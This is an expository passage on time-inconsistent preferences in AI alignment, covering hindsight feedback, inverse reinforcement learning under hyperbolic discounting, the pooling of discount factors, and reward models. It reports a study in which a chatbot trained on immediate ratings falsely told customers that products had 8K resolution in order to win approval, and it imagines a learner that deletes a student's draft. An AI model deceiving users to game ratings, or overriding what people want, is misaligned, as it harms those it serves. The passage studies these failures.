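Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when raters judge too early. In their main task, a chatbot advises a customer choosing among three products. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and only the chatbot can see which products meet it. The customer's true utility is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

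For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons between chatbot services, using a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the customer and judge. In the ordinary version, the judge compared the services right after the conversations and decisions. In the other version, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the judge first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution.

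As training with immediate feedback continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight truthfully said that none of the products had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, with half using each. Both were versions of the small model Llama-3-8B, trained directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, all participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

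| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell from first impressions which of the two chatbots was better, but the one trained on immediate feedback was much less useful to them. A language model supplied the training feedback, so the study doesn't show how often human raters would make the same mistake while training a system. However, the participants' first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had no significant correlation with its true utility, which suggests that human raters could easily make that mistake.

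Participants lowered their ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 because they learned that the product was unsuitable, so the drop is not a preference reversal. Liang and colleagues define the user's utility with an ordinary exponential discount factor. In their theory, the value a rater expects beforehand and the value in hindsight use the same utility function and differ only in beliefs about the world. The problem is that raters can't see the consequences and the chatbot can influence what they expect.

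To find time-inconsistency, an experimenter would have to tell raters the consequences in advance. If a rater knew that the television lacked 8K resolution, rated the chatbot's advice highly anyway for the pleasure of buying something that day, and predictably disapproved of the advice a week later, missing information could not explain the change. Liang and colleagues' experiment had no such condition.

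Their remedy, RLHS, changes the chatbot's incentives. Under immediate feedback, the chatbot can earn a better rating by raising the customer's hopes. In RLHS, the simulated outcome depends on the product and what the customer does, not on what the chatbot claimed about the product. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations.

Hindsight might also remove some real inconsistency from the data. Suppose an assistant advises someone on Tuesday to take the 16 rather than wait for the 30. A rater with Miller and Yampolskiy's weights would approve on Tuesday, when the 30 is worth only 15. By Thursday both dates are in the past, and the same rater might well think the 30 would have been better. Feedback collected on Thursday would then favour patient advice, even though the rater knew all the facts from the start. Liang and colleagues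 did not test this, and their shopping task involved no choice between a sooner and a later reward.

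## Can a learner tell a person's inconsistency from what the person values?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine observes a person's policy and infers a reward function that would explain it. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the person turns preferences into actions. Many IRL methods assume the person always makes the best choice. Others assume the person is noisily rational, meaning that they sometimes make mistakes but are more likely to choose better actions. The usual formula for noisy choice is the one developers fit to raters' comparisons, but with the difference in value between two actions in place of the difference between two scores.

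Most IRL methods also assume exponential discounting, as Skalse and Abate (2025) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. If the person discounts hyperbolically, a learner that uses such a method will attribute some effects of delay to her values. Suppose she weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t), so she is indifferent between 15 today and 30 tomorrow. From that indifference, the learner will infer a discount factor of 0.5. Later she gives up a reward of 1 for something that will arrive in ten days. Her own weights imply that it is worth at least 11 to her, but the learner will infer that it is worth at least 1,024, because 0.5 to the power of 10 is 1/1,024.

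### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate give an example in which a person with the same hyperbolic weights can join a gym, which is worth −1, or go home. If she joins, she can exercise in the next period, which is worth −16, or go home. Exercising gives her a benefit of 30 one period later. Going home is worth 0 and ends the episode.

At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so this is the best plan. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. If she is naive, she joins and then goes home, for a total value of −1. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and never joins. If she is resolute, she joins and exercises.

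Now suppose a machine is given the two costs and tries to infer the benefit from what she does. Its model treats her as consistent, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Type of person | What she does | Benefit the machine infers (the true value is 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Joins, then goes home | At most 17.8 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | At most 19.0 |
| Resolute | Joins and exercises | At least 19.0 |

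No value of the benefit justifies both of the naive person's choices under the machine's assumptions. Leaving implies that 0.9 times the benefit is less than 16, but then she should not have paid to join. Without data on the fee, the machine might infer that she enjoys being a member, but if it has the fee and allows for mistakes, it will infer that she joined by mistake. Under the noisy-choice formula, her two actions are about 16,000 times more likely if the benefit is 0 than if it is 30, the true value. If she does the same thing every month, the machine's confidence that she doesn't care about fitness will keep growing.

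The machine also underestimates how much the sophisticated person wants to be fit. At the start, she would pay up to 1 for a contract that forced her to exercise after joining, but a machine that estimates the benefit at below 19 would have no reason to offer her one.

The machine is roughly right about the resolute person, but it will make a bad prediction if she later faces a fresh decision. It will predict that she accepts a workout today for a benefit of 30 tomorrow, but she will refuse because the benefit is worth only 15 to her today.

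### Inferring tastes and temptations together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) treats inconsistency as one possible explanation of a person's choices. Each hypothesis about a person specifies her utilities, her beliefs, how noisy her choices are, how steeply she discounts, and whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated. A program calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each hypothesis, then uses Bayes's rule to calculate the probability of each hypothesis given those actions.

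In the program, naive and sophisticated agents differ in how they predict their own next choice. A naive agent keeps counting delays from the present, so it expects its later self to share its current discount weights. A sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero when it predicts that choice, as its later self will.

Their main scenario is a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes the second doughnut shop, and she goes in. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to the first branch, which was closer. A model without time-inconsistency has to treat her route as a mistake.

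The machine can instead learn from the inconsistency, as an example with invented distances shows. Suppose the first doughnut shop is three steps from Alice's starting point, the second is four steps away, and the café is seven. With weights of 1/(1 + t), a naive Alice divides the café's value by 8 and the doughnut's by 4, so she sets out for the café only if it is worth more than twice as much to her as a doughnut. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut counts in full and she divides the café's value by 4, so she goes in only if the café is worth less than four times as much. Her route therefore shows that she values the café between two and four times as much as a doughnut.

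Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second doughnut shop, as a sophisticated agent would. But if the noodle shop is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The program gives each explanation a probability.

In another test, the same person went to the doughnut shop twice and once took the long way round to the café. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A model that did not allow for time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts, since she chose them more often.

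Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw two episodes that suggested a preference for the café, then Alice's or Beth's route. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. In the second, participants saw only one route and wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds were also the program's top three, though false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above time-inconsistency for both people and the program. In the third, 54% of 50 participants thought that the person who had chosen doughnuts two times out of three preferred the café.

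That figure is too close to half to show that most people would agree with the program, but it shows that many people don't just count choices. The comparison can't show that either the people or the program was right, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for later work.

### Different values, identical behaviour

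Even with exact knowledge of how a person discounts and unlimited observations of her behaviour, a learner might not be able to determine what she values. Skalse and Abate prove this for noisy versions of the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents. Each version calculates a value for every available action and chooses higher-valued actions more often. In the gym example, where going home has a value of 0, the values are as follows.

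| Type of person | Joining, at the start | Exercising, after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 2 |
| Naive | 1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | −1 | −1 |

The resolute person still uses her original weights after joining, so exercising is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to her. The sophisticated person expects to leave if she joins, so joining is worth −1 to her.

If the machine observes enough choices, it can work out the difference in value between any two actions available in the same situation. For example, a naive person who joins 73% of the time must value joining at 1 more than going home. The machine can't learn anything else from the frequencies, because the person would behave the same if every action in some situation became more valuable by the same amount.

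Skalse and Abate prove that the naive and sophisticated models have no ambiguity beyond this. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in each situation, the action values they imply differ by the same amount for every action. They also prove that, for any choice of these amounts, one can find a matching reward function by working backwards from the end of the episode.

The gym example shows how much this can change. Suppose the benefit of exercise is 0 instead of 30. For the naive person to make the same choice after joining, exercising must still have a value of −1, so its cost has to fall from 16 to 1. She no longer plans to exercise, so joining must be pleasant in itself, with a reward of 1 instead of a cost of 1. This person likes having a membership card, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. She joins and leaves exactly as often as the person who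 wants to be fit and gives in to temptation.

A learner cannot distinguish these two people with any amount of data from this gym, but they need different help. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first person's best plan is to join and exercise, and the second's is to join and go home.

Two further theorems show that this problem is common for all three types, including the resolute one. Suppose a machine learns a reward function from an agent with one discount function and then uses it to plan with another. If the two discount functions differ at any delay that matters, there is an environment in which another reward function fits the observed behaviour as well as the true one but leads to a different policy. If they already differ at a delay of one step, this happens in every environment where the agent's choice of action can affect the chance of reaching some later situation, which is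 almost all environments.

The hyperbolic shape is therefore only part of the difficulty. The same theorems apply to a consistent person with a discount factor of 0.5 if the machine plans for her with a factor of 0.9. But no exponential factor matches a hyperbolic person at every delay, so a machine that plans consistently for her can't avoid the problem by using a better factor. A factor of 0.5 matches her weights one step ahead, but it still gives different plans for the two gym-goers, with the first staying at home and the second joining.

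Most of the assumptions make the learner's task easier. The learner is given how actions lead to outcomes, how the person discounts, which of the three types she is and how noisy her choices are. Skalse and Abate also assume episodic environments, which always end within a fixed number of steps, because a hyperbolic agent's total reward can otherwise be infinite. They do not establish exactly which reward functions the learner cannot tell apart under the resolute model, since a resolute agent's choice can depend on the time as well as the situation.

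### What other evidence would help?

The theorems allow any reward function. In practice a machine often knows some of the rewards, which can greatly reduce the number of reward functions that fit a person's behaviour. If it knows that joining the gym has a reward of −1, only one pair of numbers fits the naive person's behaviour, a reward of −16 for exercise and 30 for its benefit.

The machine can't use the fee to infer how much the sophisticated person values exercise. She expects to leave if she joins, so the benefit of exercise doesn't affect how much she values joining. A benefit of 0 with a cost of 1 fits her behaviour as well as a benefit of 30 with a cost of 16. The machine could tell these apart by offering her a contract that commits her to exercising. At the start, the contract would be worth 1 to her if the benefit is 30, but she would have to be paid 1.5 to accept it if the benefit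 is 0.

The machine could ask the naive person about her plans on the day she joins. If she wants to be fit, she will say that she intends to exercise, and if she only wants the card, she will say that she doesn't. As with the grocery orders, the machine would still have to rule out that she learned something after joining that changed her mind.

Decisions under uncertainty are another source of evidence about what a person values. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how people weigh one type of mistake against another when they choose between two actions without knowing all the facts. This trade-off is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, because in a clear-cut case people make the same choice whichever mistake they mind more. The result holds even for people who don't decide optimally, but it concerns single decisions, not sequences,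 so it can't be applied directly to discounting.

Researchers can also fix the rewards and infer the discount function. Schultheis and colleagues do this by observing when a person switches from one action to another. At that moment, both actions should be equally valuable to her. They choose the discount function that brings the two values closest together across all the observed switches. If exercising has a reward of −15 today and 30 tomorrow, and someone is just willing to do it, her weight for a one-day delay must be 1/2.

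Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices in the investment and line-walking tasks described earlier, after adding random errors to the switching times. The discount functions it scored highest were close to the true one. But the simulated agents were consistent, and the method assumes that the person being observed is too. Someone who joins a gym and then quits without learning anything new doesn't fit that assumption.

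### When the bias is unknown too

So far the machine has had at least a list of possible behavioural models. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what it could learn without one. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. The machine has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

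Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A learner could therefore explain the naive gym-goer's behaviour with any reward function, paired with a suitable planner.

- She wants to be fit and discounts hyperbolically.
- She wants precisely to join and go home, and she does what she wants.
- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever her reward function was.
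- She wants the opposite of what the first explanation says, and she reliably plans against her own wishes.

Observing the person in more situations would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine knows what she would do in all of them. They add that for any policy the machine adopts on her behalf, some reward function compatible with her behavior makes the policy's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

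Scientists usually deal with problems like this by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Every pair that fits is enough to calculate the person's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The second and third explanations add only a line or two of code to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation that fits can be. The fourth adds only two minus signs to the first, so those two are almost equally simple.

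Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complicated than these. It would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. They present this part of their argument as a conjecture. The argument is less persuasive for time-inconsistency alone, since the hyperbolic rule needs only one number and might explain many of a person's habits at once. Even then, favouring simpler explanations would not rule out the reversed explanation, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want.

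The machine therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what counts as roughly rational or which reward functions are plausible. They infer that people already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may believe from his confidence that his hand is even better and want to flatter him by letting him win. She calls either way, but in the first case she estimates her chances from the cards, and in the second from Bob's behaviour. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which she wanted, provided they understood what each step meant.

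### Learning the bias from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and look for weak assumptions that avoid it. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the machine knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

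Two methods use a neural network as the planner. In the first, the network learns from tasks with known rewards how the person turns rewards into actions, and the machine then uses it to infer the rewards in new tasks. In the second, the network first learns to imitate an optimal agent, and the machine then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, in randomly generated grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares each. The table shows what share of the maximum possible reward a machine earned when it planned perfectly for the reward function it had inferred.

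| Simulated person | Machine assumes optimal choices | Machine assumes noisy rationality | Machine learns planner, some rewards known | Machine learns planner, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Sophisticated | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% | 87.9% |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% |
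| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Learning the planner helped most when some of the rewards were known and the discounter's choices were noisy. With no known rewards, it did little or no better than the better of the two fixed assumptions for these four types. When Shah and colleagues also removed the initial training on an optimal agent, the average score fell to around zero, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

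The neural network's imprecise planning caused part of the trouble. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal choices, the machine scored 96.1% for the naive discounter without noise. This was better than learning the planner, even though the assumption was wrong. With noise, the exact planner scored only 47.7%.

High scores here also don't mean that the machine recognized the inconsistency. Shah and colleagues suggest that a machine can do well in these grids by finding the best square, and that it can do this by assuming the person chooses optimally, if the person eventually gets there. In the gym example, a naive person never reaches the benefit, so the machine can't find it that way.

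Assuming the wrong bias can also lead a learner to infer the wrong values. Shah and colleagues describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline because the student underestimated the work. A learner that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

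### Why a bias can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a machine can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, provided it knows the bias.

In the gym example, suppose the machine knows the two costs and knows that the person is naive, with weights of 1/(1 + t), and makes no random mistakes. She joins only if the benefit is above 27 and leaves only if it is below 32, so if she does both, the machine can infer that the benefit is between 27 and 32. If a consistent person with a discount factor of 0.9 joins and exercises, the machine can infer only that the benefit is at least 19. But if the machine mistakes the naive person for a consistent one, it infers from her leaving that the benefit is below 17.8, which excludes the true value.

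Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of deviation from perfect rationality in 20 small random environments. Each environment had 64 possible reward functions, and the machine calculated the exact probability of every one. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds were more informative than perfect rationality in at least one setting. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

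Chan and colleagues' eight kinds include a hyperbolic discounter, but this agent doesn't reverse its preference between two single rewards. Under the formula they use, a reward r that is t steps away is worth r/(1 + krt). The reciprocal of this value is 1/r + kt, so each passing step subtracts k from the reciprocals for both rewards and leaves their order unchanged. The short-sighted planner in the same paper is more relevant, because it has the kind of moving horizon that Lattimore and Hutter showed to be inconsistent.

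In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, Chan and colleagues varied how far ahead the driver planned. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it always merged between two other cars, so the learner found out almost nothing about which reward function was correct. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, one that cared a lot about speed overtook by going off the road, while the others merged. The learner then typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for a random guess.

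When the machine instead treated biased people as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Specifying the kind of bias, without its exact strength, was often enough. Even a machine that confused a short planning horizon with a steep exponential discount factor did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's because Chan and colleagues' machine chooses from a short list of reward functions, while Skalse and Abate's has to consider every possible one. The results don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann either, since someone still has to tell the machine which kind of bias to expect. Chan and colleagues also simulated one bias at a time, while real people have a mixture of biases, which may include some that nobody has identified yet.

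## Can preferences pooled from consistent people make an inconsistent machine?

A machine that serves a household or learns from many raters has to combine the preferences of people who differ in patience. Even if each of them discounts exponentially and keeps to every plan, a machine that averages what each option is worth to each person can still reverse its preferences.

### Ten next period or fourteen the period after

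Suppose a machine acts for two people who value the same things but have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. It can give each of them 10 in the next period or 14 in the period after that, and it picks the option with the higher average discounted value.

| | Now: 10 next period | Now: 14 the period after | One period later: 10 at once | One period later: 14 next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient person (0.9) | 9 | 11.34 | 10 | 12.6 |
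| Impatient person (0.5) | 5 | 3.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 7 | 7.42 | 10 | 9.8 |

The patient person wants to wait at both times, and the impatient person never does. The machine plans to wait, but one period later it takes the 10.

At first, the patient person gains 2.34 from waiting and the impatient person loses 1.5. One period later, the gain has grown by only a ninth, to 2.6, while the loss has doubled to 3. Because the impatient person cares much more about the choice once it is close, the average switches from favoring waiting to opposing it.

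The average discount curve falls by a smaller percentage each period. For delays of 0 to 4 periods, the average weights are 1, 0.7, 0.53, 0.427 and 0.359. A reward loses 30% of its weight over the first period, 24% of what remains over the second and 19% over the third. The loss eventually settles at about 10% per period, the rate for the patient person alone.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that pooling the preferences of time-consistent people who share a utility function produces time-inconsistent preferences, as long as at least two people with different discount factors have positive weight. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward at delay t is exactly 1/(1 + t), the curve in Miller and Yampolskiy's example. The same mathematics describes Sozou's average over unknown hazard rates and the case, in *Aggregating time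 preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016), of one person who is unsure which discount function to apply.

### Other ways of pooling

A programmer could instead give the machine a single discount factor of 0.7, halfway between the two. The machine would then take the 10 at both times, since the discounted values would be 7 and 6.86 at first, and 10 and 9.8 later. Jackson and Yariv point out that this method works well for choices between single dated rewards, because the machine is consistent and never rejects an option that everyone prefers.

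Pooled preferences can be inconsistent when rewards arrive in several periods. Suppose the two people can give up a reward of 14 next period to get 4.8 now and 10 two periods from now.

- Patient person: 4.8 − 0.9 × 14 + 0.81 × 10 = 0.3
- Impatient person: 4.8 − 0.5 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 0.3
- Machine with a factor of 0.7: 4.8 − 0.7 × 14 + 0.49 × 10 = −0.1

Both people want the deal, but the machine turns it down.

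Jackson and Yariv prove that no formula for pooling preferences avoids this inconsistency. They assume that everyone discounts exponentially, has a smooth, increasing utility function and shares one stream of consumption. They also require the group's utility function to be smooth and to follow any preference that everyone shares. If it is also time-consistent, its discount factor must equal some member's. When no two members have the same factor, that member's preferences alone determine the group's. The theorem needs more than two periods, and their proof uses five.

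Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, reaches a similar conclusion when each person can have a separate stream of consumption. For a group's preferences to respect unanimity, ignore the past and be time-consistent, each person's utility must be a sum over periods, and the group's must be a weighted sum of theirs. The group's preferences can be stationary only if everyone also has the same constant discount rate. Zuber thinks real people's preferences are unlikely to meet these conditions. According to *Decreasing Impatience* (2021), later economists avoided the conflict by weakening the unanimity requirement, which would let the machine refuse some deals that everyone wants.

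Majority voting has a different problem. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, with numbers added here, three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 vote on three plans.

| Rewards in three successive periods | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Two of the three people prefer the plan 11, 4, 16 to the steady plan of 10s. Two prefer 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16. But two also prefer the steady plan to 12, 4, 13, so the majority preferences form a cycle and the group has no best plan.

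### Is the impossibility about consistency?

Millner and Heal (2016) object in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that Jackson and Yariv define time consistency too strictly. Jackson and Yariv's definition compares rankings made on a single day, so it tests stationarity. Halevy's three properties imply that a group that fails this test can still be consistent if it doesn't apply the same rule at every date.

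The objection also applies to Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment, in which participants chose payoffs for other people with different assigned discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But every choice was a single decision about a fixed set of payoffs. Nobody had to revisit an earlier plan, so Millner and Heal conclude that the experiment provides little evidence about whether planners would abandon one.

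For a group that maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, Millner and Heal show exactly what consistency requires. Each person's weight has to shrink every period in proportion to that person's own discount factor. In the opening example, both people start with a weight of 1. One period later, the weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and the machine compares

- taking the 10: 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 14
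- waiting for the 14: 0.9 × 12.6 + 0.5 × 7 = 14.84.

So it still waits. These totals are twice the original averages of 7 and 7.42 because the machine is using the weights it gave each date at the start, which is fixed-date discounting applied to a group.

### Rewards that depend on history

Pitis (2023) proves a corresponding result for artificial agents in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. A Markovian reward depends only on the current situation and action. Pitis asks whether a machine can combine several Markovian reward functions, each with its own discount factor, into a single Markovian one. He requires the machine to maximize expected utility, to be time-consistent and to be indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone it serves is indifferent. The method must also work for any combination of individual preferences,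 and each person's preferences must have some effect on the result.

No Markovian reward function satisfies all of these conditions. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values. After one step, each person's part of the sum shrinks by that person's discount factor, but consistency requires all the parts to shrink by the same factor. With fixed weights, this is possible only if everyone has the same discount factor.

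Pitis illustrates the problem with a single agent that has two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a daily discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00, playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but tomorrow it faces the same calculation and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

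Letting the weights depend on what has already happened removes the inconsistency. After one day of play, the weight of play falls to 0.5 and that of work to 0.9. Working from that point is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. The same action in the same situation now earns a different reward than it did the day before.

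Pitis shows that storing one extra number per objective is enough for this, so the machine doesn't need to store its whole history. When the discount factors are constant, it is enough to keep track of time.

### The patient person takes over

The drawback of this remedy is that the most patient person gradually gains control. In the opening example, the patient person's share of the total weight rises from half at the start to 64% after one period, 95% after five and 99.7% after ten. Suppose that after five periods the machine must choose between 10 immediately and a larger reward one period later. It will make both people wait for any reward above about 11.4, although the impatient person would wait only for more than 20. At the start, the machine's threshold would have been about 14.3.

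Sozou's agent shifts its weights in the same way, but it has a reason to, since surviving is evidence that the danger is low. Time passing is not, on its own, evidence that the patient person's wishes matter more.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies how a machine should plan for several people with different constant discount factors. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can spend $1 million each on an expansion, after which each will earn $6 million a year. Alice would expand at once because her discount factor is 2/3, while Bob never would because his is 1/3. The plan with the highest combined value is to wait two years and then expand.

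A machine that restarted with equal weights every year would always prefer to wait another two years, so it would never expand. Its total would be $13.5 million by the original weights, compared with about $14.1 million for the best plan. The machine can carry out the best plan only if it keeps track of how many years have passed.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best plan for any such group needs only a counter of this kind. After a limited number of steps, the plan follows the most patient person's preferences and uses the others' only to break ties. A computer can find this plan efficiently if the discount factors aren't too close together. Finding the best rule that ignores the time is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

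In the hotel example, Bob at least gets two years without the expense before Alice's preference prevails. Millner and Heal use a similar point to defend the shrinking weights. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still gave them equal weights would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

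This defence is weaker in the opening example, where the impatient person gets nothing early in return for waiting. It is also harder to apply to decisions that affect successive generations. When a country decides how fast to extract its oil, Millner and Heal expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, although they don't claim that it should.

Pitis also thinks that the first period's preferences shouldn't bind the machine forever. One of his compromises is to reset the weights every N steps. Another, called historical discounting, moves them slightly at each step towards the current starting weights. He tests this on a version of the work-and-play example in which the agent gradually comes to value one day of play in ten. If the agent carries its weights forward in full, it plays once and then works forever, ignoring its new preference. If it keeps no memory of past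 weights, it plays for five days before settling into the new routine, and its plan is worth only 2.635 by the original weights. With a memory setting of 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. This is close to the maximum of 3.200, but the agent is no longer perfectly consistent.

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests looking at how people share things over time, for example by taking turns or queuing. Such schemes could give the impatient person a say later, though they too would depend on a record of whose turn it was.

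### Does this happen in a reward model trained on many raters?

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model trained in the standard way on raters' comparisons ranks answers by Borda count when the raters differ in ways its inputs don't capture. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives, not the average of the raters' utilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the result is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible model.

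Whether Borda counting produces a reversal depends on the raters' mistakes. Suppose half of the raters have a discount factor of 0.9 and half have 0.5, and each uses their own discounting to advise a user on whether to take 10 or wait for 14. If they never make mistakes, half of them recommend waiting at both times, so their combined advice doesn't change.

Now suppose the raters choose by the noisy formula that reward models assume, with the values in the first table. One period ahead, 91% of the patient raters and 18% of the impatient ones recommend waiting, or 55% overall. When the 10 is available immediately, the figures are 93% and 5%, or 49% overall. The two options now differ more in value to the impatient raters, so fewer of them choose waiting by mistake. The reward model would learn to recommend waiting when the 10 is one period away and taking it when it is available, although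 no rater's underlying preference had changed.

This is only a calculation, and no published test of a reward model for this pattern has been found. Pitis argues that his impossibility result extends, for practical purposes, to systems such as language models, which choose at random but favour better options. He considers this extension less well justified than the main theorem because choosing at random is not always rational.

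A more faithful average of people's preferences could make the problem worse. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses raters' response times as well as their choices to recover the average preference of a mixed population. This avoids the distortions of Borda counting, but if the comparisons involved delayed rewards, the machine would return to the average preference in the first table, which reverses over time.

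The problem matters when raters compare outcomes that occur at specific times, such as savings plans or treatment schedules, and the machine has to make or revisit those choices as time passes. Most of the comparisons that developers collect, like the bread recipes, don't involve timing.

In such a case, the remedy would require more than a single set of pooled scores, because the machine would also need the rate at which each group's weight should shrink. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that in tasks with several steps, a learner should keep a separate, coherent reward function or policy for each group. If the learner also recorded each group's discount factor, it could update the weights over time.

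## Do language models weigh sooner against later as people do?

Developers train large language models on human writing and, in most cases, on people's judgements of the models' answers. If machines pick up human discounting from data, these models are an obvious place to look for it. Researchers have tested them as psychologists test people, with a series of choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Some models' answers follow a hyperbolic curve, while others follow no sensible curve.

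### From choices to a curve

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum in 12 months. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the researcher asks each question many times. If the model waits for $1,500 in 20% of its answers, for $2,000 in half of them and for $3,000 in 90%, its indifference point at 12 months is $2,000. A year's delay then has a weight of 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. The researcher repeats this for other delays and finds the curve that best fits the weights.

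One delay is not enough to determine the shape of the discount curve. The table shows two hypothetical models that are both indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year.

| Delay | Hyperbolic model is indifferent at | Exponential model is indifferent at |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1,500 | $1,414 |
| 12 months | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 36 months | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| 60 months | $6,000 | $32,000 |

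At six months the two are only $86 apart, which a noisy set of answers could easily hide. The long delays separate them.

A hyperbolic curve measured this way shows that the model's answers are not stationary but, as with Halevy's students, it doesn't show that the model would change its mind as the dates approached. The same is true of the test for hyperbolic discounting in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which compares a choice between near rewards with a choice between distant ones.

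### The curve of GPT-4o

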